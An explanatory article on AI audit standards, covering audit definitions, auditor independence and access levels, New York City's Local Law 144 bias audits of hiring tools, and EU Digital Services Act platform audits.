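# AI audit standards and their effect on transparency and system behaviour

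## What an AI audit is and how it could make a system more transparent

An AI audit is an independent assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, meant to hold someone accountable for the result. Banks, employers, hospitals and social media companies all use AI systems whose workings outsiders cannot see, and lawmakers have turned to audits as one way to check whether those systems do what their owners claim. An audit standard is a published set of requirements for what an audit covers, how the auditor does the work and what goes into the report. Supporters of such standards usually promise more transparency and hope that the systems will improve too. Either effect can occur without the other, because an audit can inform people about a system that never changes, or lead a company to fix a fault without disclosing it.

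AI auditing draws on several older practices. The most familiar is financial auditing, whose legal basis in the United States *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) traces to the Securities Act of 1933. Aerospace engineers have audited how aircraft components fit together since the 1960s. Social scientists contributed the audit study, in which two testers who differ in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord, and researchers look for differences in treatment over many such pairs. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed testing algorithms in a similar way. Laws requiring AI audits followed, including one in New York City in 2021 and one in the EU in 2022. The field is still unsettled. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the AI model to the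 system around it, and nearly two-thirds of them proposed an approach without applying an existing one.

### The parts of an audit

The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Audit* reproduces the International Organization for Standardization (ISO)'s general definition of an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. To illustrate, suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applicants from 0 to 100 and refuses everyone who scores under 60. The model relies heavily on the length of an applicant's domestic credit history. As a result, the lender refuses 15% of recent immigrants who would have repaid, compared with 10% of other applicants who would have repaid.

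An audit here might cover the model alone, or the model together with the loan officers who can overrule it. An auditor who looks only at the model will miss an officer who overrules it for friends. Most existing checks focus on the model alone. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI apply to the model and 3% to the full system.

The criteria for an audit have to exist before it starts. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary for such checks, includes this condition in its notes on the word "audit", and *Auditing of AI* (2024) also treats a predefined baseline as essential. Without one, the auditor can describe the five-point gap between the two groups of borrowers but has no basis for calling it a failure.

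The auditor draws a conclusion from evidence such as test results, records or interviews. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that an external audit needs a definite conclusion, such as pass or fail, so that other people can act on it. Accountants give formal conclusions of this kind under ISAE 3000, a professional standard for assurance work other than the audit of financial statements.

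The ISO definition omits the audience and the consequence of an audit. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) includes both by making accountability part of the definition. Under this definition, an assessment has to play some role in a judgement that matters about a real, named system. This excludes academic papers that study fairness in the abstract, however good their measurements.

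Evaluation and verification are related activities that often go by the same name. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, defines evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or organisation, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. Measuring the lender's 15% and 10% is evaluation. If the lender advertises that it turns away creditworthy people at the same rate in every group, checking that claim is verification. ISO/IEC uses "verification" more strictly, only for claims about things that have already happened, and uses "validation" for claims about how the model will perform in some intended future use. An audit can draw on evaluation, verification or both, and adds independence, criteria and a reported conclusion. The distinction matters most when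 a company claims very little, because a lender whose only claim is that it "considered fairness" would easily pass verification. Brundage and colleagues raise the same problem with developers who say only that they thought about safety, so they want auditors to apply outside standards as well as check the company's own claims.

### Who does the auditing

Auditors vary in how independent they are, and the usual labels for these differences are confusing. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, a first-party audit is one by the system's provider or by a consultant the provider controls. A second-party audit is one by someone with a user's interest in the system, such as a bank about to buy a scoring model from a vendor. A third-party audit is one by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the system. A certification firm can be a third party even if the audited company hires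 and pays it.

AI researchers mostly classify auditors by contract instead. Costanza-Chock and colleagues call a hired outsider a second party, and only someone with no contractual tie to the target a third party. Under that scheme, *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) classes the independent audits that large platforms must commission under EU law as second-party. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call the same auditors "external", and Birhane and colleagues call them "internal". An accounting firm doing one such audit can therefore be called second-party, external, internal or, in the ISO sense, third-party. The ISO sense is the one that matters for certification, and it defines a third-party audit as one done by a body that neither built nor uses the system, whoever pays for it.

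The researchers' convention, unlike the ISO one, takes account of who pays the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites clear precedents in other industries of auditors being compromised because the client chose or paid them. Auditors without a contract avoid this problem, but Birhane and colleagues note that they struggle to get information and may face retaliation when they publish. In-house auditors usually see the most, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe in *Can AI be Auditable?* that their results rarely reach anyone outside the company. Outsiders also tend not to believe those results.

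### What the auditor gets to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access, the last termed "outside-the-box". The right-hand column below applies each kind to the invented lender.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Claims it can support | What it might reveal at the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Freedom to send inputs and see outputs | How the system behaves on the cases tried | The model refuses creditworthy immigrants more often |
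| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | How near the system came to a different output | Many of those applicants miss the threshold by a point or two |
| White-box | The model's internal numbers and calculations, and the ability to train it further | Why the system behaves as it does, and what it could do after changes | Length of credit history drives the refusals |
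| Documents and staff | Training data, code, internal test results, minutes, interviews | How the organisation built the system, and what it knew | The lender's own tests showed the gap before launch |

Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the least an auditor should accept. Such access gives the auditor evidence about the system itself rather than about someone's description of it. The auditor can use the same test after the developer changes the underlying method, and can run it before launch on hypothetical applicants.

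They also show how to set up such an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor presumes, for example, that the model refuses creditworthy people in both groups at the same rate, and rejects that presumption only if the data would be very unlikely if it were true. Suppose the auditor has the files of 400 people from each group who repaid loans granted before the model existed. The model refuses 60 of the immigrants and 40 of the others, a gap of 0.05. If the true rates are equal, the standard error of that gap is √(0.125 × 0.875 × 2/400), or about 0.023, where 0.125 is the refusal rate over both groups together. The gap is therefore 2.1 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that wide about 3 times in 100, so the auditor rejects the presumption at the customary 5% threshold. If the auditor had only 100 files from each group, with the same refusal rates, chance would produce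 such a gap more than one time in four, and the same model would pass.

The choice of presumption matters as much as the sample. If the rules require the lender to show that the gap is tolerably small, the 100 files would not clear the lender either, because they are compatible with anything from a 4-point gap in the immigrants' favour to a 14-point gap against them. In practice, whoever writes the standard makes these choices, which Cen and Alur liken to legal presumption and burden of proof.

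Black-box testing has limits that a larger sample cannot remove. An auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and the results depend on which ones. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test cases in advance can adjust the model's answers to those cases without fixing the flaw. Testing a product through its public interface is harder still. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), guardrails on the released version can hide the model's capabilities, and limits on the number of queries may prevent statistically significant results.

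Cen and Alur accept much of this, including that auditors cannot learn from black-box results what developers intended or whether they followed best practice. But they think access to the entire learning pipeline is often unnecessary, because an audit procedure meant for many systems cannot be tailored to the details of each one. Casper and colleagues want white-box and outside-the-box access wherever the stakes call for closer scrutiny. How much access an audit needs probably depends on the claim being tested. For a loan model with a yes-or-no output and a numerical criterion, black-box tests provide most of the evidence needed. They are a poor basis for claiming that a general-purpose model has no dangerous ability, since such an ability may not appear until someone trains the model further.

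The company usually chooses which documents and interviews to provide, so the auditor has to establish that nothing material is missing. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade an audit by how much the auditor must take on trust.

### What becomes visible, and to whom

Brundage and colleagues use "transparency" only for information that is fully public. Many other writers use it more loosely, and an audit can inform some people without informing everyone. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, an audit can add to transparency by revealing hidden features of a system, or it can replace transparency by having the auditor inspect the system so that others do not have to.

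An audit can show how a system behaves, such as how often it errs and for whom. It can also show how the organisation works, including who approved the launch, what tests they ran and what happens to complaints. Finally, it can show how the audit itself was done, including the criteria, the auditor's access, the sample and the fee. People tend to forget these details about the audit, but the other findings mean little without them. For example, a finding of "no significant disparity" is less reassuring if the auditor had only 100 files per group.

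The audience may be the public, a regulator or a customer, and it varies independently of the subject. If a lender publishes its refusal rates for creditworthy applicants, anyone can learn something about the model's behaviour. If it obtains a certificate for its risk management and shows it to the investors who buy its loans, those customers learn something about the organisation's practices. Neither disclosure can replace the other, and a lender could hold the certificate whatever its refusal rate. A refused applicant learns nothing from a full confidential report to a regulator, though the report may help her more than a published figure would.

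Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Brundage and colleagues argue that many safety and security details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They suggest giving full reports to boards and sometimes regulators, and redacted versions to everyone else. Outsiders would then depend heavily on what the redacted versions include.

### From an audit to a changed system

None of this changes the loan model. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes accountability as a chain of steps. A forum, meaning whoever is entitled to call the company to account, asks for an explanation, receives a response, discusses it, passes judgement and imposes a sanction. The developer then updates the system. The equivalent chain for an audit has roughly six steps, and a failure at any of them can leave the lender's model unchanged.

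1. The system falls in scope. Suppose the law covers only fully automated decisions. The lender has a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal, and no audit takes place.
2. The auditor gets access. The lender allows twenty queries a day for a week, which is far too few to detect a five-point gap.
3. The auditor finds the fault. The criteria mention only men and women, so nobody compares immigrants with other applicants.
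4. Someone with the power to act learns of it. The report goes to a middle manager under a non-disclosure agreement, and the board and the regulator see a one-page summary.
5. The company responds. The board reads the finding, works out that a repair would cost money and that inaction would cost nothing, and moves on.
6. Somebody checks the fix. The engineers remove credit history from the model, which then picks up much the same information from the age of the applicant's bank account. Nobody repeats the test.

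A chain of steps like this can easily fail even when each step is fairly reliable. If every step had an 80% chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded, the whole chain would succeed about one time in four. This figure is only an illustration, but it fits what Birhane and colleagues found, which is that AI audits seldom lead to product changes, recalls or new policy. The last step is also never quite finished, because companies keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every finding reported with the conditions under which it holds.

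Kun argues that there is no accountability without a sanction, which makes the fifth step the most important. But his model also allows for shortcuts, in which a company updates its system as soon as someone asks an awkward question, or because it expects a bad judgement. The lender, for example, might test for the gap and close it the month before the auditor arrives. The audit would have prompted that fix, but the report would not show it, so a count of faults found and fixed will miss some of the good that audits do.

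### Audit washing

The main general objection to AI audits is that a weak one can be worse than none. The German Marshall Fund uses the term "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for inadequate audits that give false assurance about problematic or illegal practices. If the lender's audit had failed at the third step, the lender could still truthfully advertise its model as independently audited. A rejected applicant would find it harder to get her complaint taken seriously, and a busy regulator would have a reason to investigate other companies first.

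A careful auditor with a narrow brief can unintentionally mislead people who never read the brief. Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and the narrower job the auditor took on. Standards can make this problem worse. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* that when a standard is vague enough for a poor audit to comply with it, compliance gives undeserved credibility to both the audit and the audited system.

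The usual answer to this objection is better standards and more disclosure. The German Marshall Fund, which makes the objection strongly, still favours audits on those terms. That answer seems right but incomplete, because disclosure protects only people who can understand it or have someone to interpret it for them. Few loan applicants will look up an audit's sample size, so their protection depends a good deal on whether a regulator, a journalist or a large customer asks which system the auditor examined, against what criteria, with what access, and how long ago.

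## Bias audits of hiring tools under New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). Its Local Law 144 covers software that screens people for jobs and promotions. Employers that use it must have an independent auditor compare how the software treats people of different sexes and races, and must publish the results. The calculations involve little more than division, so outsiders can follow them easily. Researchers have since collected the published audits, and a state auditor has examined how well the city enforces the law.

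### What the law requires

The city council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to any tool that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give candidates a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. According to an official guide, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers software that decides which applicants get an interview, but not software that searches a CV database for people to invite to apply. It applies only to jobs based at an office in the city at least part of the time, and to remote jobs attached to such an office.

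The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. Under Subchapter T of the Rules of the City of New York, a tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same CV-scoring software. One gives the score 60% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 40%, while the other reverses the weights. The first employer needs an audit, but the second does not as long as it never uses the score to overrule the recruiter.

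The employer needs a new audit every year. The auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a material financial interest in either. This makes the auditor a third party in the ISO sense, although the employer or the vendor still chooses the auditor. The city does not approve or license auditors.

The employer then posts a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which characteristics the tool assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer can refuse unless another law requires one.

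An employer that skips the audit, the summary or the notice faces a civil penalty. The Rules of the City of New York set the penalty at $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each later one, and somewhat more if the employer fails to respond. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

These penalties do not depend on the audit's results. DCWP states in its guide that the law does not require any specific action, even if the results seem to show that the tool disadvantages a group. An employer whose software rejected every woman could therefore comply with Local Law 144. The employer would very probably be breaking federal, state and city discrimination laws, but DCWP does not enforce those and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

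### How auditors calculate the results

The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group if the tool decides who moves forward, or a scoring rate if the tool gives scores. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate the impact ratio.

- Selection rate = people in the group whom the tool selects ÷ people in the group who applied
- Scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ people in the group with a score
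- Impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group that did best

The auditor repeats the calculation for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. The law does not require figures on age, disability or pregnancy.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.42, so the women's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84.

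People usually compare the impact ratio with 0.8 because of the four-fifths rule in US employment law. Under this rule of thumb, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. A ratio above or below 0.8 does not settle whether an employer has discriminated. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) describes the city's calculations as consistent with the federal guideline, but the city did not adopt the threshold. In one of the worked examples in its rules, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so the women's impact ratio is 0.33. DCWP uses the example to illustrate a properly conducted audit and does not comment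 on the result.

The impact ratio is unstable for small groups. In another of the city's examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. An auditor may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, but must explain the omission and still report the group's selection rate. DCWP has not set a test of statistical significance.

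Missing data can matter even more. Suppose the tool in the first example also rejected 40 applicants whose sex nobody had recorded. The auditor leaves them out of the calculation, reports a ratio of 0.84 and notes that 40 people were of unknown sex. If all 40 were women, the tool actually selected 42 of 140 women, a rate of 0.30, and the true ratio is 0.60. If half were women, the ratio is still 0.84, but it falls below 0.8 with as few as 23 women among the 40. The auditor cannot estimate the applicants' sex, because DCWP forbids the use of inferred demographic data.

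Audits of scoring tools also compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers use the median as their cut-off. Suppose software scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.48 ÷ 0.52, or 0.92, which looks fine. But if the employer interviews only applicants who scored over 90, and those are 20 men and 8 women, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.40. The published audit would still show 0.92, and an applicant reading it could not tell that the ratio for interviews was much lower. An audit can also overstate the disparity, if a tool scores two groups differently in the middle of the range but similarly at the top.

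### What the published audits contain

The most thorough study of the results is by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). DCWP keeps no public collection of the audits, so the team spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations, which contained 116 separate audits. (They counted each combination of tool and job as one audit.)

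Researchers found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. The difference does not measure non-compliance, because such software often but not always includes automated screening, and some of that screening will fall outside the city's definition.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of the impact ratios in a smaller set of 13 distinct reports were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because those 13 reports contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each, so a typical report will include about one low ratio even if only 4% of ratios are low. A vendor and a critic could therefore give opposite impressions of the audits by each accurately quoting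 a different figure.

The reported ratios are also less certain than they look. Some applicants' race or sex was missing in 83% of the audits, and in several the people with missing data far outnumbered the rest. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rate that each group could have had. If *x* applicants have no recorded sex or race, the lowest rate assumes that they all belonged to the group and that the tool rejected them all:

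lowest rate = selected ÷ (applied + *x*)

highest rate = (selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*)

In the example above, with *x* = 40, the women's rate could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.59 if nobody knew what had happened to the 40, and their ratio anywhere from 0.60 to 1.17. When the team applied this method to the real audits, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which the authors say is unlikely in practice. The share that could have been below 0.8 dropped to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others. The true share is unknown.

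The published figures may also describe other employers' applicants. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, and the law lets an auditor pool such records from many employers and many kinds of job. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. A company that supplied 100 of 10,000 records could therefore publish a reassuring ratio that had almost nothing to do with its own hiring, and readers usually could not tell. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results for tools from the vendor HireVue in audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, with no clear explanation of why they matched. Pooling may also conceal differences between jobs. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study which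 found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

An auditor may use test data if there are too few historical records, and DCWP sets no requirements for where the test data come from. About 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another report used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. These data could reveal little about how the tools treat real people.

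Many reports also lacked basic facts. The law requires the date when the employer began using the tool, but 86% of the audits omitted it, and 62% did not identify the job. The impact ratio compares each group with the group that did best, so it should never exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the standard of comparison.

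Some companies still made broad claims about their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of "any biases", although the public version apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave a "pass" to tools for which the vast majority of applicants had no demographic data, and the researchers found no published case of that auditor failing a tool. This comes close to audit washing, which the law makes easy because it requires numbers but no conclusion, so companies can supply their own.

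### What auditors could see

An auditor can calculate everything the law requires from a spreadsheet with each applicant's sex, race and result. The auditor never has to run the tool, so this is less than the black-box access that Cen and Alur regard as the minimum. A spreadsheet can show that Black applicants did worse than white applicants, but not whether changing the name on a CV would have changed its score.

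Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues described serious difficulty in obtaining the data they thought they needed, according to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues. They also worried that the law left so much open to interpretation that an unscrupulous company could choose whichever data gave the best result. Data is hard to obtain partly because the law binds the employer, while the vendor usually controls the software. Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings. The city could not easily have fixed this, since it has authority over employers within its borders but not over software companies based elsewhere.

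### Employers that published nothing

Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and check the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and transparency notices from 13 (about 3%).

Wright and colleagues argue that nobody outside the companies can know whether the other 95% were breaking the law. An employer may have no audit on its website because it does not use such a tool, has never heard of the law, has decided that the law does not cover its tool, or is still looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the report somewhere hard to find, or done the audit and kept the results private to reduce its legal risk. They use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether an employer has complied. Researchers can count the companies that comply,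 but they cannot calculate a rate of non-compliance because they do not know how many companies the law covers.

Companies also have a legal reason not to publish poor results. Rejected applicants and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence, and the EEOC would normally need a complaint before it could get such information. No federal body has promised to protect employers that disclose under a local law. A discrimination case can cost far more than the city's penalties, so a cautious lawyer might advise a client to give the score less weight and skip the audit. If employers with poor results do this more often than others, the published audits will show better results than hiring tools in general would. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain why nearly all the ratios they saw were above 0.8.

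### How the city enforced the law

On 2 December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a report on DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the system "ineffective".

DCWP had relied mainly on complaints from the public, and it received two about these tools in the whole period, according to Hoodline (2026). A low number was to be expected, because few applicants know that software has screened them, let alone that the software needed an audit. But the Comptroller's staff also found that complaints often failed to get through. Of their test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

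DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. These are only potential violations because nobody has investigated them fully. DCWP's reviewers had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. DCWP had taken the companies' names from lists compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and the comparison does not cover employers that should have published an audit but did not.

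*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the fullest account of the city's reply. It appeared on the blog of DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking, more use of the technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year.

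DCWP would not commit to studying why it gets so few complaints, setting up ways to find violations without them, or fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals matter more than the promises, because better handling of complaints will not help much if almost nobody complains. The city is still unlikely to contact an employer that wrongly decides its tool is exempt and publishes nothing.

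DCWP has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note from the law firm WilmerHale. Sam Levine, who had been commissioner for ten months when the note appeared, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions one of several priorities. The firm advises companies to list any hiring tools that the law might cover.

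The law itself shows less sign of change. In August 2026, DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still directed employers to the 2023 rule and guide, and still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how these tools and other algorithms affect employees. A bill from May 2026 would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement, but it would not change what an audit must contain. Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), which reviewed the law in August 2026, still said that enforcement would tighten if DCWP carried out the recommendations. No fine under Local Law 144 is publicly known.

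### Whether any hiring tool changed

No employer or vendor is known to have altered or withdrawn a hiring tool because of a Local Law 144 audit's findings. Such cases may exist, but the published audits are a poor way to detect them. Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare successive years but could find a 2024 report to match only 13 of the 25 from 2023. Some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. The reports lacked version numbers and other details, so the researchers could not tell whether a ratio differed because the vendor had changed the software or because different people had applied. Employers and auditors also tended to replace the old report with the new one at the same web address. The researchers dropped one report from their study because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy.

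Vendors may have adjusted their tools before the audits. Wright and colleagues note that employers and developers have strong reasons to aim for a ratio of 0.8, since a lower one attracts scrutiny under discrimination law. Such adjustments would help explain the many ratios above 0.8, but so would employers' freedom to withhold bad results, and the two explanations cannot be separated using the published figures. The incentive comes mostly from federal law, which may be weakening. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the Trump administration is attacking the protection against practices with a discriminatory effect. Burrows regards that protection as crucial for workers screened by AI systems.

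Two states have since chosen other approaches. Illinois amended its human rights law so that, from January 2026, an employer violates it if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect. New York City only requires employers to measure that effect. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from the New York model but requires notices rather than audits. Cunningham and Witt add that Connecticut's courts may consider an employer's bias testing when they hear a discrimination claim, which gives employers some reason to test without being required to.

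Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) provides the closest thing to evidence of changed behaviour. It reports that some New York City employers stopped using the tools or avoided them altogether because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. These employers were responding to the duty to publish an audit, not to an audit's findings, so they may have rejected fair tools as well as unfair ones. It is hard to say whether applicants benefited, because the usual alternative is a human recruiter, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

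## Annual audits of large online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires much broader audits than Local Law 144, which requires one set of calculations about one kind of software. Once a year, an independent auditor judges whether each of the largest online platforms and search engines meets dozens of legal obligations. These range from providing a contact address to limiting the harm that recommender systems, which choose what each user sees next, might do to children. The platform then publishes the audit report with a written reply. Two full rounds of reports appeared in late 2024 and late 2025, and a third is now appearing.

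### What Article 37 requires

The audit duty applies to services that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates these services and enforces the law against them. They include services from Meta, Google and X, the marketplaces AliExpress and Zalando, and Pornhub (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 the Commission added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT, the last as a search engine. These three have until the end of December 2026 to comply (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*), so their first audits are unlikely to appear before late 2027.

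Under Article 37 of the DSA, the platform chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, must not have audited it for more than ten years in a row, and must not accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data, including data about its algorithms. As written, this rule gives auditors far more access than a New York bias auditor gets.

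The Commission's delegated regulation on audits, which supplements the Act, sets out how auditors should work and report. For each obligation, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or explains why no conclusion was possible. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. This rule is demanding because there are so many obligations. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), an audit of the social network X, covers 75. If a platform had an independent 98% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing all 75 would be only about 22%. The overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how well a platform is doing, and the individual conclusions matter more.

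If a conclusion is not positive, the auditor recommends specific measures. The platform then has a month to adopt an "audit implementation report" on what it will do about each recommendation. It may refuse a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures. It must publish the audit report and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit, but may redact confidential details. A negative opinion carries no automatic penalty. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA, but it has to establish the breach itself.

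### How ISAE 3000 audits work

Most of the auditors followed the accountants' standard ISAE 3000 and aimed for "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists five techniques that auditors use under this standard. To see how they work, suppose a company requires two managers to approve any payment above €10,000.

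- Inspection: the auditor reads the rule and looks at a sample of approved payments.
- Observation: the auditor watches two managers approve a payment.
- Inquiry: the auditor asks the finance staff what happens when a manager is on leave.
- Confirmation: the auditor asks the bank whether its records match the company's.
- Re-performance: the auditor enters a test payment with one approval and checks that the software blocks it.

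These techniques work well here because the rule is stable. If the software blocks the payment in March, it will almost certainly block it in April unless someone changes the software, so a few tests can support a conclusion about the whole year.

A recommender system is much less stable. It keeps learning from new data, its engineers run frequent experiments on it, and it shows different things to different people. An auditor who inspects the code can learn which factors the system uses, but not what it will show a 14-year-old who has spent a week watching videos about dieting. Re-performance with one account on one afternoon reveals little about other accounts or other months. The company's own explanations may not help either. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never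 commented on anything.

The standard is only partly to blame. ISAE 3000 leaves the nature, timing and extent of the tests to the auditor's judgement, so an auditor could run test accounts for a month. The delegated regulation requires tests, including tests of algorithms, where the auditor has "reasonable doubts" about compliance. Holznagel argues in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that whistleblowers, journalists and researchers have given auditors plenty of reasons for such doubts. Yet EY stated in its report on YouTube that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports.

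The audit criteria were also weak. The DSA uses words such as "timely" and "frequently" without defining them, so someone has to define them before an auditor can test compliance. In its contract with Meta, EY agreed not to give opinions on legal interpretation. For Facebook, it used the text of the law as its criteria and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had any. Holznagel objects that such an audit measures compliance with the platform's reading of the law, but he found the definitions informative. They showed, for example, that Facebook blocks users for frequently posting illegal content only after seven violations in a year, and that the block lasts 24 hours. Outsiders had not known this and can now argue that the threshold is too lenient.

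### How auditors tested recommenders and advertising

Solarova and colleagues compared the first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, looking at three obligations that concern algorithms. Platforms must let users choose between the recommender options they offer, including one that does not rely on profiling. They must not show profiling-based advertisements to users whom they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. They also must not target advertisements by profiling people on sensitive data such as health, religion or sexual orientation.

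| Platform and auditor | Choice of recommender | Profiling of minors | Sensitive data in advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Said it had validated the sorting of minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figure | Checked that advertisers cannot select sensitive categories |
| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Took the user's stated age as "reasonable certainty" | Relied on a contract that makes the "data controller" responsible for an advertiser's data |
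| TikTok (KPMG) | Could not get enough evidence that the settings worked throughout the year | Left the platform's ability to identify minors unexamined because of a Commission investigation | Checked that the system blocks advertisements containing banned keywords |

The auditors applied the same law but tested different things. A setting can be easy to find and still have no effect. Campaign groups had complained that the option without profiling on Facebook and Instagram does not stay selected, and Holznagel notes that the auditor did not mention this as a problem. The advertising tests had a similar gap. An advertiser who cannot select "diabetes" may still reach much the same people by selecting an interest in sugar-free recipes, and none of the tests would have detected this.

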